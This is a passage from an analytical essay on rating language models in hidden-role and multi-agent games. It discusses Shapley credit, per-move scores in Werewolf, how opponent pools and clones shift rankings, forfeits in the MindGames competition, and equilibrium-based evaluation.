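Most recent work applying Shapley values to language models concerns teams that cooperate openly on a task, without opponents. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's solo score predicts how much it adds to a team. They used five pools of three to eight models, 12 ways of combining them (such as debate, or sending each question to one model) and 12 sets of test questions. They measured each model's contribution by leave-one-out, which needs n + 1 runs for a team of n models, instead of the 2^n needed for exact Shapley values.

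Solo score and contribution were not significantly correlated in 12 of 15 combinations of pool and method type, and were only weakly correlated (at most 0.29) in the other three. The leave-one-out measure may partly explain this, because it gives near-zero credit to capable models that duplicate one another, and a small difference between two noisy scores correlates poorly with anything. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer a model's value as a villager from its scores on reasoning tests.

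Feng and colleagues then trained one model, Qwen 3.6 27B, in a team with three fixed partners and rewarded it for the team's result instead of its own answers. Compared with models trained by five other methods, it was the strongest team member in 21 of 24 settings, and it raised the team's score by 4.0 to 5.4 points on average. They didn't have to run the team without the model, because the partners' score on a question is the same for every attempt and cancels when training compares the attempts. Likewise, the reference model's win rate cancels when comparing two candidates for a Werewolf seat.

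Some methods named after Shapley use leave-one-out instead. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner that assigns subtasks to worker agents, and credits each worker with the change in the final result when its contribution is masked. The trained system averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, against 30.81 for the best competing method without individual credit. The share of worker calls that made the result worse fell from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent. Only about 13 per cent of the trained system's calls counted as useful, but this may be an undercount, because masking one of two workers that found the same fact doesn't change the result.

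In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), self-interested agents negotiate over rewards. In its escape-room example, one agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever so that the other can leave and collect 10. The pair gains 9 points and the Shapley value gives each agent 4.5, so the one that escapes should hand over 5.5. For longer tasks, the printed formula uses the same leave-one-out contribution for every coalition. In the escape room, that would credit each agent with all 9 points if a lone agent earns nothing. The agents also estimate their own contributions, which would not work in a game where some players have reason to lie about theirs.

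*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates Shapley values by running the coalitions. Four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, bid for each task with a short plan and grade one another's plans. One agent carries out the winning plan. Four agents form only 16 coalitions, and an agent left out of a coalition takes no part in any stage of the process. On the hardest coding tasks, the largest model earned 66 per cent of the credit and the smallest none. When the agents could also learn from past auctions, the largest model's share was 30 per cent and the smallest's was 9 per cent.

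Without the memory of past auctions, the largest model had the biggest share of the credit at every level of difficulty, although it didn't always carry out the most tasks. Alazraki and colleagues attribute this to its grading of the other models' plans. Similarly, a score based on whole-team results can reflect the contribution of a Werewolf villager who never leads an accusation but judges other players' claims well.

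### Opponents and secrets

A system that chooses among four models can run without one of them, but a player removed from a Werewolf game must be replaced by a reference model. Werewolves also respond to the villagers they face, while test questions stay the same whichever models answer them. A village's Shapley values therefore apply only to the reference model and mix of opponents used to compute them.

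Because roles are hidden, the value of A and B together depends on whether A believes B, so a good seer can have a negative interaction with a suspicious villager. The formula allows for this, and a player's credit may be negative. But a negative credit doesn't show who was at fault, because the Shapley value splits the loss from a failed conversation equally between the two players, just as it splits a gain.

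Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object to rerunning a team without one member. Besides the extra compute, the other agents see a different conversation and respond differently, so the rerun no longer explains what happened in the original game. The objection about changed responses is fair if the aim is to explain one particular game, but it is less of a problem for a rating, because how the others respond to a model is part of the model's effect on the team, and averaging over many games reduces the noise.

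Their alternative needs only one run. A language model reads the transcript and traces each part of the final answer back to the agents whose statements that part relied on. The method then computes Shapley values from those links. In a medical question-answering team of three agents, it used 85.7 per cent fewer model calls than running every coalition, and its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.814 with the ranking from running every coalition.

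The method needs an answer whose parts can be traced and graded, but a game of Werewolf ends only in a win or a loss. An analyst could treat the vote that removed a werewolf as the answer and trace the arguments behind it. That would credit the seer whose warning the village repeated, but not the villager who voted correctly without giving a reason, or the doctor whose protection kept the seer alive long enough to speak.

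## Scoring a player's moves instead of the team's result

An analyst can also score each player's moves instead of the team's result. In the example game, counting good investigations and votes would give different scores to the seer and the villager who voted against it. Moves also provide more data than results, since a villager who survives three days casts three votes in a game with only one result. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a good move.

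### Survival, identification and votes

The simplest measures come from DSGBench, an earlier collection of strategy games for testing language models. Key-role survival is the share of games in which a player with a special role, such as the seer, survives to the end. Identification precision is the share of a player's guesses about others' roles that are correct. Voting success is the share of a player's votes at critical moments that succeed.

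Xia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *WereWolf-Plus*, added a score for each role:

| Role | Score |
|---|---|
| Seer | werewolves investigated ÷ werewolves in the game |
| Witch | potions that saved a village player or poisoned a werewolf ÷ potions used |
| Hunter (may shoot someone on dying) | shots that hit a werewolf ÷ shots fired |
| Sheriff (elected; proposes a target before a second vote) | votes that switched to the sheriff's target ÷ votes cast |
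| Werewolf | α × share of rounds survived + (1 − α) × 1 if alive at the end |

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1. In the main experiment, one model played four werewolves and another played the remaining eight seats, for ten games per configuration.

Such scores can show what a win rate can't. When Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, played the village side against GPT-4o-mini, its voting success was 0.91, but its special roles scored only 0.39 on a combined measure of survival and skill. Xia and colleagues infer that good reasoning by the ordinary villagers made up for poor use of the special powers.

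The scores also depend heavily on the opponent. Doubao's voting success was 0.91 against GPT-4o-mini's werewolves but 0.37 against DeepSeek-V3's, and its identification precision was 0.89 against the first and 0.46 against the second. With a memory of earlier votes, its voting success rose slightly against DeepSeek-V3 but fell to 0.65 against GPT-4o-mini. Chance also has a large effect over only ten games. A hunter has one shot per game, and a seer who dies after the first night can't score above 0.25 when there are four werewolves.

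Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had far more data, 31,472 Werewolf games. They computed the three DSGBench measures on all of them, and the eight models scored almost alike. Key-role survival was about 0.5 for most models, identification precision about 0.65 for all of them, and voting success close to 1. The margin and speed of victory hardly varied between models either. With so many games, chance can't have hidden a difference of several points, yet the ratings based on wins put Gemini 3 Pro Preview clearly above GPT-5 mini.

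They think this happens because capable models learn to settle on one target during the discussion, since a player who stands apart may give away its role or private knowledge. The final vote then shows what the group agreed on, whatever each player privately thought. A model that has correctly identified a werewolf may even vote for someone else to protect its cover. Survival is also a misleading measure, because sacrificing a key role is sometimes the team's best move.

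The voting figure supports this explanation. If villagers nearly always voted for werewolves, two rounds of voting would end the game and the village would almost never lose, but it won only 56.7 per cent of the self-play games under the same rules. The measure probably counts a vote as successful when the player voted for is then eliminated, so it would mostly measure agreement with the group.

### Comparison with strong human players

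Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, also object to survival as a measure, because a werewolf can survive by echoing the villagers while contributing little. They reject checking votes against the true roles as well, because players sometimes cast a misleading vote on purpose. Instead, they compare models with a person who played well.

The researchers used more than 80 games from Panda Kill, a televised Werewolf show. For each game, they took the most valuable player on the winning side and stopped the record at decisive moments. A model sees the public information available at each moment and chooses among nine statements or plans. The correct one paraphrases what that player did. In a separate test, the model votes and guesses which players are on the other side. Its vote counts as correct if it matches the chosen player's.

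Since the most valuable player can be a werewolf, a deceptive move can be the right answer. In one question, the player is a werewolf posing as the guard, and the right answer is to hint that a fellow werewolf should end the day's debate by revealing himself and leaving the game at once.

Song and colleagues tested 15 models, and eight chose the right option less than half the time. The table shows five of the models.

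| Model | Right option chosen | Vote matches the person's | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The researchers describe GPT-5-nano's score of 0.32 as close to random, but random guessing among nine options would score 0.11. DeepSeek-R1 came second at choosing what to say and do but was worse than GPT-5-nano at identifying opponents, so the columns can't all measure one general skill at Werewolf.

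Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is also suspect, because Song and colleagues used the same model to write the questions and the wrong options. People checked the options, but the model may still be better at spotting wrong options it wrote. Two strong players may disagree about the best move, but the test accepts only one answer. Choosing the most valuable player from the winning side also means that some of the luck in the result still affects the test.

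### Records of what players believe

A vote alone doesn't show whether a player misread the game or had a reason to mislead. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, tackled this with a separate program that estimates, from each player's point of view, every other player's role. When somebody makes a claim, votes or dies, the program updates its estimate:

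new log-odds = old log-odds + w × d × c

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The weight w depends on the type of event, d is the direction the event points, and c is how credible the observer finds the speaker. The researchers set these values by hand. An auditor can then compare each player's choice with the program's top suspect.

The agents all ran the same DeepSeek model and played nine-player Werewolf with three werewolves. In 200 games where the agents could not see the estimates, the witch used poison 29 times and killed a village player 22 times. In 200 games with the same random seeds where they could see the estimates, the witch used poison 11 times and killed a village player four times. The village's win rate rose from 20.5 to 39 per cent.

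Gao and colleagues don't claim that better information caused this rise. The agents' choices matched the top suspect only 21 per cent of the time. In smaller tests of 150 games each, the village won 31.3 per cent when only the werewolves saw the estimates and 25.3 per cent when only the village did. That difference could be due to chance, but if the estimates helped the village reason, it should have won more often when only it saw them.

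Agreement was low partly because a werewolf knows its partners, so its top suspect is usually one of them, and it has good reason not to vote for that player. Agreement was 37 per cent when only the village saw the estimates and 9 per cent when only the werewolves did. A score based on agreement would therefore penalize werewolves for playing their role. It is also unclear whether agreement is good play for villagers. When the researchers pressed the agents harder to follow the estimates, agreement rose from 25 to 28 per cent, but the village's win rate did not improve.

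Gao and colleagues distinguish departures from the estimates that harm the team, departures that the conversation justifies, and strategic ones, such as a werewolf voting against a partner to look innocent. They have not yet sorted departures into these classes on a large scale, so the audit can find particular mistakes but can't score a model.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, asked agents to state their beliefs and graded the answers. Each agent lists the players it suspects of being werewolves and receives an F1 score, which combines the share of its suspects who are werewolves with the share of the werewolves it named. If the game has three werewolves and an agent names two players, one of them correctly, the shares are 1/2 and 1/3 and the F1 score is 0.4.

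The agent also records the intended effect of each speech, and an influence score measures whether the other players' later votes move toward it. Zhang and colleagues count a villager as successful when others follow it in voting against a werewolf, and a werewolf as successful when villagers suspect one another or leave the werewolves alone.

They then used these scores as rewards to train small open-weight models. Training on wins alone had given erratic results across six games. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at 0.38. Training on belief and influence scores, with extra credit for events such as removing a werewolf, raised the village's win rate in nine-player Werewolf from about 10 per cent to at least 95 per cent. This is the best evidence that move scores capture something that matters for winning. But a village wins by removing werewolves, so the extra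 credit comes close to rewarding the win.

The trained model then played the village in 100 games against each of nine different models as werewolves, winning between 72 and 96 per cent depending on the opponent. Its F1 score for identifying werewolves ranged from 0.52 to 0.64. Across the nine opponents, the F1 score had a correlation of 0.91 with the win rate, compared with 0.49 for the influence score. Since the trained model was the same throughout, the differences in its F1 score must come mostly from how well the opposing werewolves hid.

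Zhang and colleagues also collected 178 ratings of complete games from evaluators who didn't know whether the trained or the untrained model was playing the village. The evaluators saw every role, speech and vote, and the village players' private beliefs. They gave marks from 1 to 5 and were told not to give a high mark merely because the village won. The trained model averaged 2.52 overall against 1.43 for the untrained one, and 2.38 against 1.21 for strategic correctness. Across 74 matched pairs of games, the trained model got a higher overall mark in 42, the same mark in 25 and a lower one in 7.

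The evaluators could see who won, and the trained model won far more often, so their ratings may partly reflect the results. Zhang and colleagues describe the evaluators as invited people, but one of their checks leaves out games against Qwen3.7-Plus because that model overlapped with the evaluator. This implies that a language model gave at least some of the ratings. The ratings cover only village play, so they offer no evidence about judging werewolves.

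### Individual statistics in online games

Video games record far more about each player than Werewolf does, and some of their rating systems use this information. Tom Minka, Ryan Cleven and Yordan Zaykov of Microsoft published TrueSkill 2 in 2018. It extends TrueSkill with individual statistics, including a player's kill count and tendency to quit. Two teammates whose ratings are equally uncertain can therefore get different updates from the same win.

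*PandaSkill* (De Bois, Parmentier et al., 2025) removes the team's result from the rating update. It rates professional players of League of Legends, a game between two teams of five in which each team member has a different role. For each role, it trains a separate model to predict from a player's end-of-game statistics whether that player's team won. It then converts the predicted chance of winning into a percentile from 0 to 100, which puts all five roles on the same scale. The rating system OpenSkill then treats the game as a contest among ten individuals, ranked by percentile.

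In a 2024 playoff game, Faker scored 81 and his rating rose, while his teammate Zeus scored 28 and his rating fell. The system also adds a rating for each region, because players from different regions rarely meet.

De Bois and colleagues tested their ratings on five years of professional matches and found that the ratings predicted results better than existing methods and agreed more closely with experts. Hidden-role tournaments could use the same prediction test. An identification or voting score belongs in a rating if including it predicts later games better than using past results alone. Game Arena's released records are large enough to try this.

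PandaSkill's method would be harder to apply to werewolves. A model trained on game results would learn that a werewolf usually loses once its partner is eliminated. It would then give a low score to a werewolf who voted against a partner already certain to be eliminated, even though that vote may have been the best move available.

### Good play that does not show

Measures that reward visible good play are likely to be unfair to the minority side, whose players must hide their roles. In the example game, player 5's bluff nearly removed the seer, but the werewolf formula in WereWolf-Plus gives player 5's silent partner a higher score because the partner survived a day longer.

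Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in Avalon. If the evil side fails to win through the missions, it can still win if one of its members, the Assassin, correctly names the good player who is Merlin. When the researchers trained a model to play the Assassin based on wins alone, it won more often but wrote shorter messages. It often gave only brief agreement during the missions and votes, and focused on the final guess. A measure of participation or persuasion would have recorded a decline.

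Private belief records avoid part of this problem, because a werewolf can tell the organisers what it thinks without revealing anything to the other players. But werewolves already know who is on which side, so asking them to identify the werewolves tests nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest instead estimating who the werewolves think the seer, witch and hunter are, since they most need to find those players. Asking for beliefs may also change how agents play, and the MafiaScope test of private questions was too small to rule that out.

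Zhang and colleagues' influence score for werewolves allows for concealment, because it counts villagers who suspect the wrong people. A werewolf can score well without looking clever or helpful. However, werewolves win when villagers keep voting for one another, so the score is again close to the team's result. It also brings back the problem of dividing credit, because both werewolves benefit when the villagers turn on each other, even if only one of them caused it.

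## How the pool of opponents and teammates changes the ranking

The village that Zhang and colleagues trained won 72 per cent of its games against one model's werewolves and 96 per cent against another's. A single rating averages over such differences, so it depends on which opponents took part and how often each played.

Suppose models X and Y play the impostors in a game like Among Us, and the crews they meet are either gullible or sceptical.

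| Impostor | Wins against gullible crews | Wins against sceptical crews |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 30% |
| Y | 60% | 50% |

If a share g of the crews is gullible, the win rates in per cent are

X: 30 + 50g

Y: 50 + 10g

X is ahead only when 40g > 20, where g is the share of gullible crews, so more than half of the pool must be gullible. X leads by 65 to 57 in a tournament with 70 per cent gullible crews and trails by 45 to 53 in one with 30 per cent. Both models play the same way in the two tournaments, and more games would reduce the uncertainty in each result without making the rankings agree.

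Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings adjust for opponents' strength, but they don't remove the problem because they assume that one crew is harder to beat than another by the same margin for every impostor. By the Elo formula, X's results put the sceptical crews 388 points above the gullible ones, but Y's put them only 70 points above. The fit must use one gap for both. When X and Y have met the same opponents equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them by total wins, so the order again depends on the share of gullible crews.

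### Copies of a model

Adding copies of a crew already in the pool can change the ranking. Suppose a pool has three crews, two of them gullible, and X wins 63 per cent of its games while Y wins 57 per cent. The developer of the sceptical crew then enters two more versions that play just as the original does. Only two of the five crews are now gullible, so X falls to 50 per cent and Y, at 54 per cent, takes first place.

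Near-copies, or clones, can have the same effect. The eight models in Game Arena's Werewolf tournament come from four companies, two from each. If each company's two models play alike, the pool has four styles of play instead of eight. An average over the pool counts every clone, while the equilibrium ratings in the next section are designed to give clones no extra weight.

### Teammates, and opponents a model never meets

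The pool also includes teammates, whose strength affects how much a better player raises the win rate. In the earlier example, replacing a werewolf with one rated 120 points higher raised the team's win rate from 50 to 59 per cent. If the team already won 91 per cent of its games, the same replacement would raise the rate only to 93 per cent. Raw win rates therefore differ less between models when games are lopsided, whether because of strong teammates or weak opponents.

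The Elo formula corrects for that compression, but not for teammates who make a particular skill useless. For example, a seer who finds werewolves but explains itself badly can do well among villagers who trust any seer, but poorly among those who want reasons.

Many tournaments, such as He and colleagues' SocialGym, also leave out games between a model and itself, so each model faces a slightly different set of opponents. Suppose X's own crew is gullible and Y's is sceptical, and the pool has two more models, one with each kind of crew. Against all four crews, X and Y would each win 55 per cent of their games. But X never plays against its own gullible crew, so it wins 47 per cent, while Y never plays against its own sceptical crew and wins 57 per cent.

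If models never play against themselves, a model that is good at detecting lies gets a higher impostor score than it would against the full set of crews, because it doesn't face its own crew, which would have been hard to fool.

### Results that run in a circle

Clashing styles can also produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70 per cent of games. Elo gives all three the same rating and so wrongly predicts 50 per cent for every pairing. Adding a clone of a model helps the models that beat it. If somebody enters a clone of C, B wins 57 per cent of its games overall, C wins 50 and A wins 43.

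Game Arena's Werewolf results contained no circles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) once the sample was large, so a single order fits those eight models reasonably well. It fits the poker results less well. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rank GPT-5 mini last of ten models, with a loss of 95 big blinds per 100 hands. Yet it won 65 per cent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash Preview, both of which rank above it.

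The same tournament shows how much one weak player can matter. Poker is zero-sum, so GPT-5 mini's losses added 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to the average result of the other nine models. Grok 4 came third with 27 big blinds per 100 hands, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90 per cent of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result in the tournament. Without GPT-5 mini, Grok 4's score would probably fall more than most, possibly below that of Claude Opus 4.5, which finished fourth, less than ten big blinds behind.

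### Which models the others listen to

The pool may also affect which agents the others listen to. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated social networks of 20 to 40 agents using five open-weight models. They gave each agent a persona copied from an account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rotated the models among the personas to compare the same persona on different models.

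In 94 per cent of the runs that included them, agents on gpt-oss-20b drew more comments than agents on any other model. The same persona received 23 per cent fewer comments per post on Magistral-Small than on gpt-oss-20b. Popularity also depended on the commenters' model. Agents on gpt-oss-20b commented on one another's posts 44 per cent more than chance would predict, and on posts by agents on Magistral-Small 34 per cent less.

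With two models in a network, the model behind an agent explained 10 per cent of the variation in comments per post. With four, it explained 32 per cent, while the persona's share fell from 9 to 6 per cent. Roytburg and Ippolito take this to mean that the model matters more as more models are mixed. Part of the rise may come from which models they mixed. Every four-model network contained both gpt-oss-20b and Magistral-Small, the most and least popular models, whereas only one of the ten possible two-model networks contains both.

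The paper's robustness check shows a similar sensitivity. The share explained in two-model networks ranged from 2 per cent (without GLM-4) to 25 per cent (without Magistral-Small), depending on which model's runs were left out.

These networks have no winners or losers, and a comment in them isn't a sign of trust. But a villager in Werewolf has to get a response before it can persuade anyone, so if some models tend to ignore others, a good reasoner could rank low in one pool of players and high in another.

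### Two pools at MindGames

The MindGames competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference is the best-documented case of pools affecting ratings. According to *MINDGAMES*, 76 teams submitted 944 agents, from small fine-tuned models to elaborate programs built around GPT-5. The agents played Codenames, Secret Mafia, Colonel Blotto, and a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma on Guertler and colleagues' TextArena platform. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields. In the prisoner's dilemma game, players talk and then choose whether to cooperate with each opponent.

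Secret Mafia was one track, and the other three games together were another. Each track had an Efficient division, for open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters, and an Unlimited division. An open ladder ran from July to October 2025, followed by a final stage of 4,264 games with fresh ratings. Efficient agents played only one another, while Unlimited agents also played the organisers' baseline agents.

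The team In2AI entered the same trained 8-billion-parameter model in both divisions of the three-game track, perhaps with different sampling settings. It came first in both, with a rating of 34.2 in the Efficient division and 38.0 in the Unlimited division, which allowed much larger models. Ratings from the two pools therefore don't share a scale.

Teams often entered several near-copies of the same agent. In2AI had seven of the top ten Unlimited agents in Colonel Blotto, and most of their names differ only in the stage of training or the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. The ten Unlimited agents listed for Secret Mafia include two each from four teams. An agent can also take up much of the pool by playing more games. One of the ten Secret Mafia agents, built on gpt-oss-120b, played 538 games, more than the other nine combined.

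Matchmaking also affected the ranking in the Efficient division, where agents mostly met others with similar ratings. Five agents played 354 games of Colonel Blotto there, and 77 of those games ended in a forfeit. All 77 forfeits came from Odyssean's agent, which forfeited all but two of its games. Corleone's agent was the opponent in 71 of them, and it won 73 of its 183 games overall. Two consecutive invalid moves count as a loss, so Corleone's agent must have won only about two of the 112 games it played to the end. It finished fourth of five, with a rating of 17.4 to Odyssean's 5.5. The organisers consider Colonel Blotto one of their cleaner games, which was true for the top three places.

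### The error-survival confound

Secret Mafia had far more errors, with at least one in 444 of its 882 final-stage games (50.3 per cent). Most were invalid moves, and 45 were attempts by a doctor to protect a dead player. The game silently corrected mistakes by doctors and detectives. It gave a player who made an invalid vote one more try, then removed them if they failed again.

The top Efficient agent, from RLGaming, made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while other players made errors in 129. Failed games lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with a normal length of 8 to 12. *MINDGAMES* calls this an error-survival confound, meaning that an agent can rank high because other players make invalid moves or forfeit. The paper concludes that robustness to failures, more than skill at social deduction, determined the Secret Mafia ranking.

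The figure of 129 games needs some care because it comes from very few agents. The seven ranked Efficient agents filled 798 seats, or 133 games of six players, so nearly every agent played in nearly every game. Order of the Phoenix's agent made errors in 111 of its 132 games, enough on its own to make errors look almost universal. If all but one of the 133 games contained an error, then about 42 per cent of the other 749 Secret Mafia games did too.

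"Opponents" probably includes teammates, since the released data use that word for all the other players in a game. In Secret Mafia, any two players are on the same side with probability 7/15, so an agent that never fails has a failing player on its own side almost as often as on the other side, while the failing agent suffers from its own mistakes every time. This explains why Order of the Phoenix's agent won only 14 per cent of its games. It doesn't explain the order at the top, where Odyssean's Secret Mafia agent made no errors and won 46 per cent, while second-placed Tungsten made errors in ten games and won 64 per cent.

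The published totals don't show how well RLGaming's agent played in games without a forfeit. It won 95 of its 130 games. Another player's forfeit affected 61 of them, and its own forfeit affected four. Suppose it lost those four. If it won all 61 of the others affected by a forfeit, it won 34 of the remaining 65 games, or 52 per cent. If it won only 32 of the 61, it won 63 of the remaining 65. An analyst could use the released game records to find out which case is closer to the truth.

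### Two warning thresholds

The organisers propose that readers treat a live tournament's ranking as a measure of robustness to other players' failures if more than about 30 per cent of games contain an error and the median failed game ends before half the expected length. Secret Mafia meets both conditions, while Colonel Blotto, with errors in 8.5 per cent of games, does not. Codenames falls in between, with errors in 38.6 per cent of games and failed games that last three or four turns.

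The test is easy to apply but has several weaknesses. The organisers chose the thresholds after seeing the four games it classifies correctly. The 30 per cent limit does not account for the number of players. If each player makes an error in 10 per cent of games, 19 per cent of two-player games contain an error, but 47 per cent of six-player games do. A rate for the whole game can also hide problems in one part of the pool, as in Colonel Blotto, where the Efficient division's rate was 22 per cent.

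The test also misses errors that the rules hide. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors because the program replaced every invalid choice with "cooperate", which an opponent can exploit. SocialGym treats an unreadable reply as no action. In Game Arena's Werewolf, a model that fails repeatedly forfeits its turn, which the rules allow. These fallbacks keep the game going, but they turn a formatting problem into weak play, which lowers the model's rating as if it lacked skill.

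### Ratings against total reward

The organisers also compared TrueSkill with total reward, which adds one for every win and subtracts one for every loss. In the three-game track, the agents' total rewards ranged from about −120 to +170, while their TrueSkill ratings ranged from about 0 to 50. In Secret Mafia, the organisers describe Efficient agents as having positive ratings and rewards near zero, and Unlimited agents as having higher rewards but lower ratings.

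One proposed explanation is that agents who meet equals win about half their games, so their rewards stay near zero. Another is that agents may have gained rating points when other players failed. But the best Efficient agents don't have rewards near zero. RLGaming's agent, with 95 wins and 35 losses, has a total reward of +60, and Tungsten's has +38. Revac_8, the Unlimited winner, has +34.

Total reward and TrueSkill would give different results even without any errors. Total reward grows with the number of games and does not account for who the opponents were. TrueSkill does account for the opponents, but its ratings depend on the pool and on how it handles unequal teams. Neither measure can show whether an Unlimited agent is better or worse than an Efficient agent it never played.

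### Farming weak opponents

During the open ladder, the organisers kept baseline agents online to keep the queue moving. Some entrants raised their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baselines, a practice the organisers call rating farming.

In Elo, an agent can inflate its rating by repeatedly playing ("farming") a baseline that is rated too high. Suppose a baseline rated 1500 plays at 1300 strength. An agent correctly rated 1500 has an expected score of 50 per cent against it but wins 76 per cent of the time, so it gains about 8 points per game on average with K = 32. The gains stop once the agent's rating has risen, or the baseline's has fallen, far enough for the rating gap to match the results.

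For the final stage, the organisers mostly paired submitted agents with one another, required more games and fixed the baselines' ratings. Pairing entrants with one another reduces farming. Fixing the ratings helps only if they are accurate. An overrated baseline would never lose rating, so the visitor in the example could climb all the way to 1700. The organisers also found the final pools too small and suggest more than 15 active models in each track.

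### Frozen opponents

A fixed set of opponents prevents new entries, clones and matchmaking from changing the pool. An early example is *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023), in which language models played Avalon against simple rule-based bots. On the good side, ChatGPT won 22.2 per cent of its games, compared with 38.2 per cent for a bot in the same position. On the evil side, ChatGPT won 66.7 per cent and the bot won 61.8 per cent.

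These bots base their decisions only on how many players sabotaged each mission. They ignore the discussion and the voting record, so nothing a player says can change what they do. The pool was stable, but it couldn't measure how well a player persuades or deceives others through speech, the skill that most distinguishes hidden-role games from other games.

The MindGames Reference Set (MG-Ref), the fixed pool used in the competition's offline test, consists of language-model agents. For Secret Mafia, it contains the top four Efficient agents. The organisers picked only agents that rarely caused errors, and these four forfeited in 0 to 9 per cent of their final-stage games, compared with 33 per cent for Order of the Phoenix's agent. Because the Efficient division required open weights, analysts can in principle run the same opponents years later, which they couldn't do with a commercial model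 that its maker had retired.

A game needs six players, but the new agent and four reference agents make only five, so one reference plays two seats. Each reference takes the extra seat equally often, and the new agent plays every seat equally often. This schedule largely removes uneven matchmaking and farming, where an agent raises its rating by repeatedly playing weak opponents. It also makes two new agents comparable even if they never play each other. The organisers caution that five distinct agents are too few for stable ratings, and advise reading a rating as an estimate of skill against these particular opponents.

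The organisers chose the reference models partly by their rank in a tournament game that, they say, mostly measured the ability to survive errors. The four small models may also share a style, so the pool could be mostly gullible or mostly sceptical without anybody knowing. Freezing the pool would then keep that bias in the ratings of every later agent.

As models improve, a frozen pool also becomes less useful for telling them apart. If one new model is level with the references and another is 100 rating points stronger, they win 50 and 64 per cent of their games when each plays a whole side, and about 190 games each are enough to detect the difference. If they are 500 and 600 points stronger than the references, they win 94.7 and 96.9 per cent, and detecting the difference takes about 1,200 games each.

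If the reference opponents never change, developers can also train against them. RLGaming's fine-tuned Colonel Blotto agents already specialised in beating particular troop allocations. A high score against MG-Ref might eventually show only that a developer has learned to exploit four small models from 2025. Adding new references avoids this, but the new scores are then no longer comparable with older ones. A practical compromise would be to keep the old references as fixed anchors, add newer ones every season, and publish separate results against each group.

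### Balanced round robins

In a balanced round robin, every pair of models meets equally often, and each model plays both sides equally often. Game Arena schedules every pair, and He and colleagues also balance the sides. This design prevents a model from gaining by choosing its opponents or playing more games against weak ones. It also prevents a baseline from filling half the seats.

It doesn't stop clones, because each one enters as another full opponent. It also leaves out games between a model and itself unless the organisers add them. And it fixes the pool for only one moment, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list among their limitations. As new models arrive and old ones become unavailable, the record can split into groups with few games between them. A model that joins late may have no games against those that have left.

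Analysts can measure how much the ranking depends on the pool by removing one model at a time, refitting the ratings and recording which places change, as Roytburg and Ippolito did for their social networks. In team games, this means removing every game in which that model played. With eight models in eight seats, dropping one could leave few games or none, which is another reason to vary the line-ups. A small change in the order would be reassuring, but this test can't show how kinds of players who never took part would affect the ranking.

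### Counting forfeits separately

Forfeits can reverse a ranking even in a one-on-one game. Suppose A never forfeits and wins 45 per cent of the games that both players finish. B forfeits 15 per cent of its games and wins 60 per cent of the finished ones. The table shows the results when opponents forfeit 40 per cent of the games that A or B does not forfeit, and when they forfeit only 5 per cent.

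| Opponents forfeit | A wins overall | B wins overall |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 65% |
| 5% | 48% | 53% |

A ranks first only when its opponents are unreliable. A single win rate doesn't show this, but a forfeit rate and a separate win rate for finished games would.

Such forfeits are common in other games. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tests language models on xiangqi, or Chinese chess. With a restricted view of the game, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 forfeited 310 and 313 of their 357 trials before playing a move. *ChessArena* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and some other models lost many chess games by forfeit even when they had a list of legal moves.

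*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* uses a rating method that gives each AI model separate profiles for reliability and playing strength. One part of the method predicts whether a game will end early through a timeout or repeated invalid moves. The other predicts a win, draw or loss if the game is finished. Both parts draw on the same small set of skills, which the researchers estimate for 57 AI models from about 38,000 two-player TextArena matches in 30 games.

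Deleting the forfeited games would be worse than modelling them, because forfeits are not random. In Game Arena's chess tournament, models needed more retries against stronger opponents, and most retries came after the opening. A common mistake was leaving the king in check. A model that forfeits mainly when it is losing would look stronger than it is if only its finished games counted.

To apply to hidden-role games, the framework would need to cover teams instead of two players. A forfeit by one villager hurts the other villagers and helps the werewolves, regardless of how well they played. The model would need a forfeit rate for each agent in each role, and an estimate of how much losing each role changes a side's chance of winning. The MindGames records list the agent in every seat and the reason each game ended, so an analyst could try this on Secret Mafia.

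## Ratings from an equilibrium between models and roles

Copies of a model distort an average because each copy counts as a separate entry. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes treating evaluation as a game between two players, here called choosers to distinguish them from Werewolf players. One picks a model and the other picks a test. The model chooser earns the model's score on the test, and the test chooser loses the same amount.

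Suppose model A scores 80 on arithmetic and 40 on translation, while model B scores 50 and 60. A leads on average by 60 to 55. If we add a second copy of the translation test, B leads by 57 to 53.

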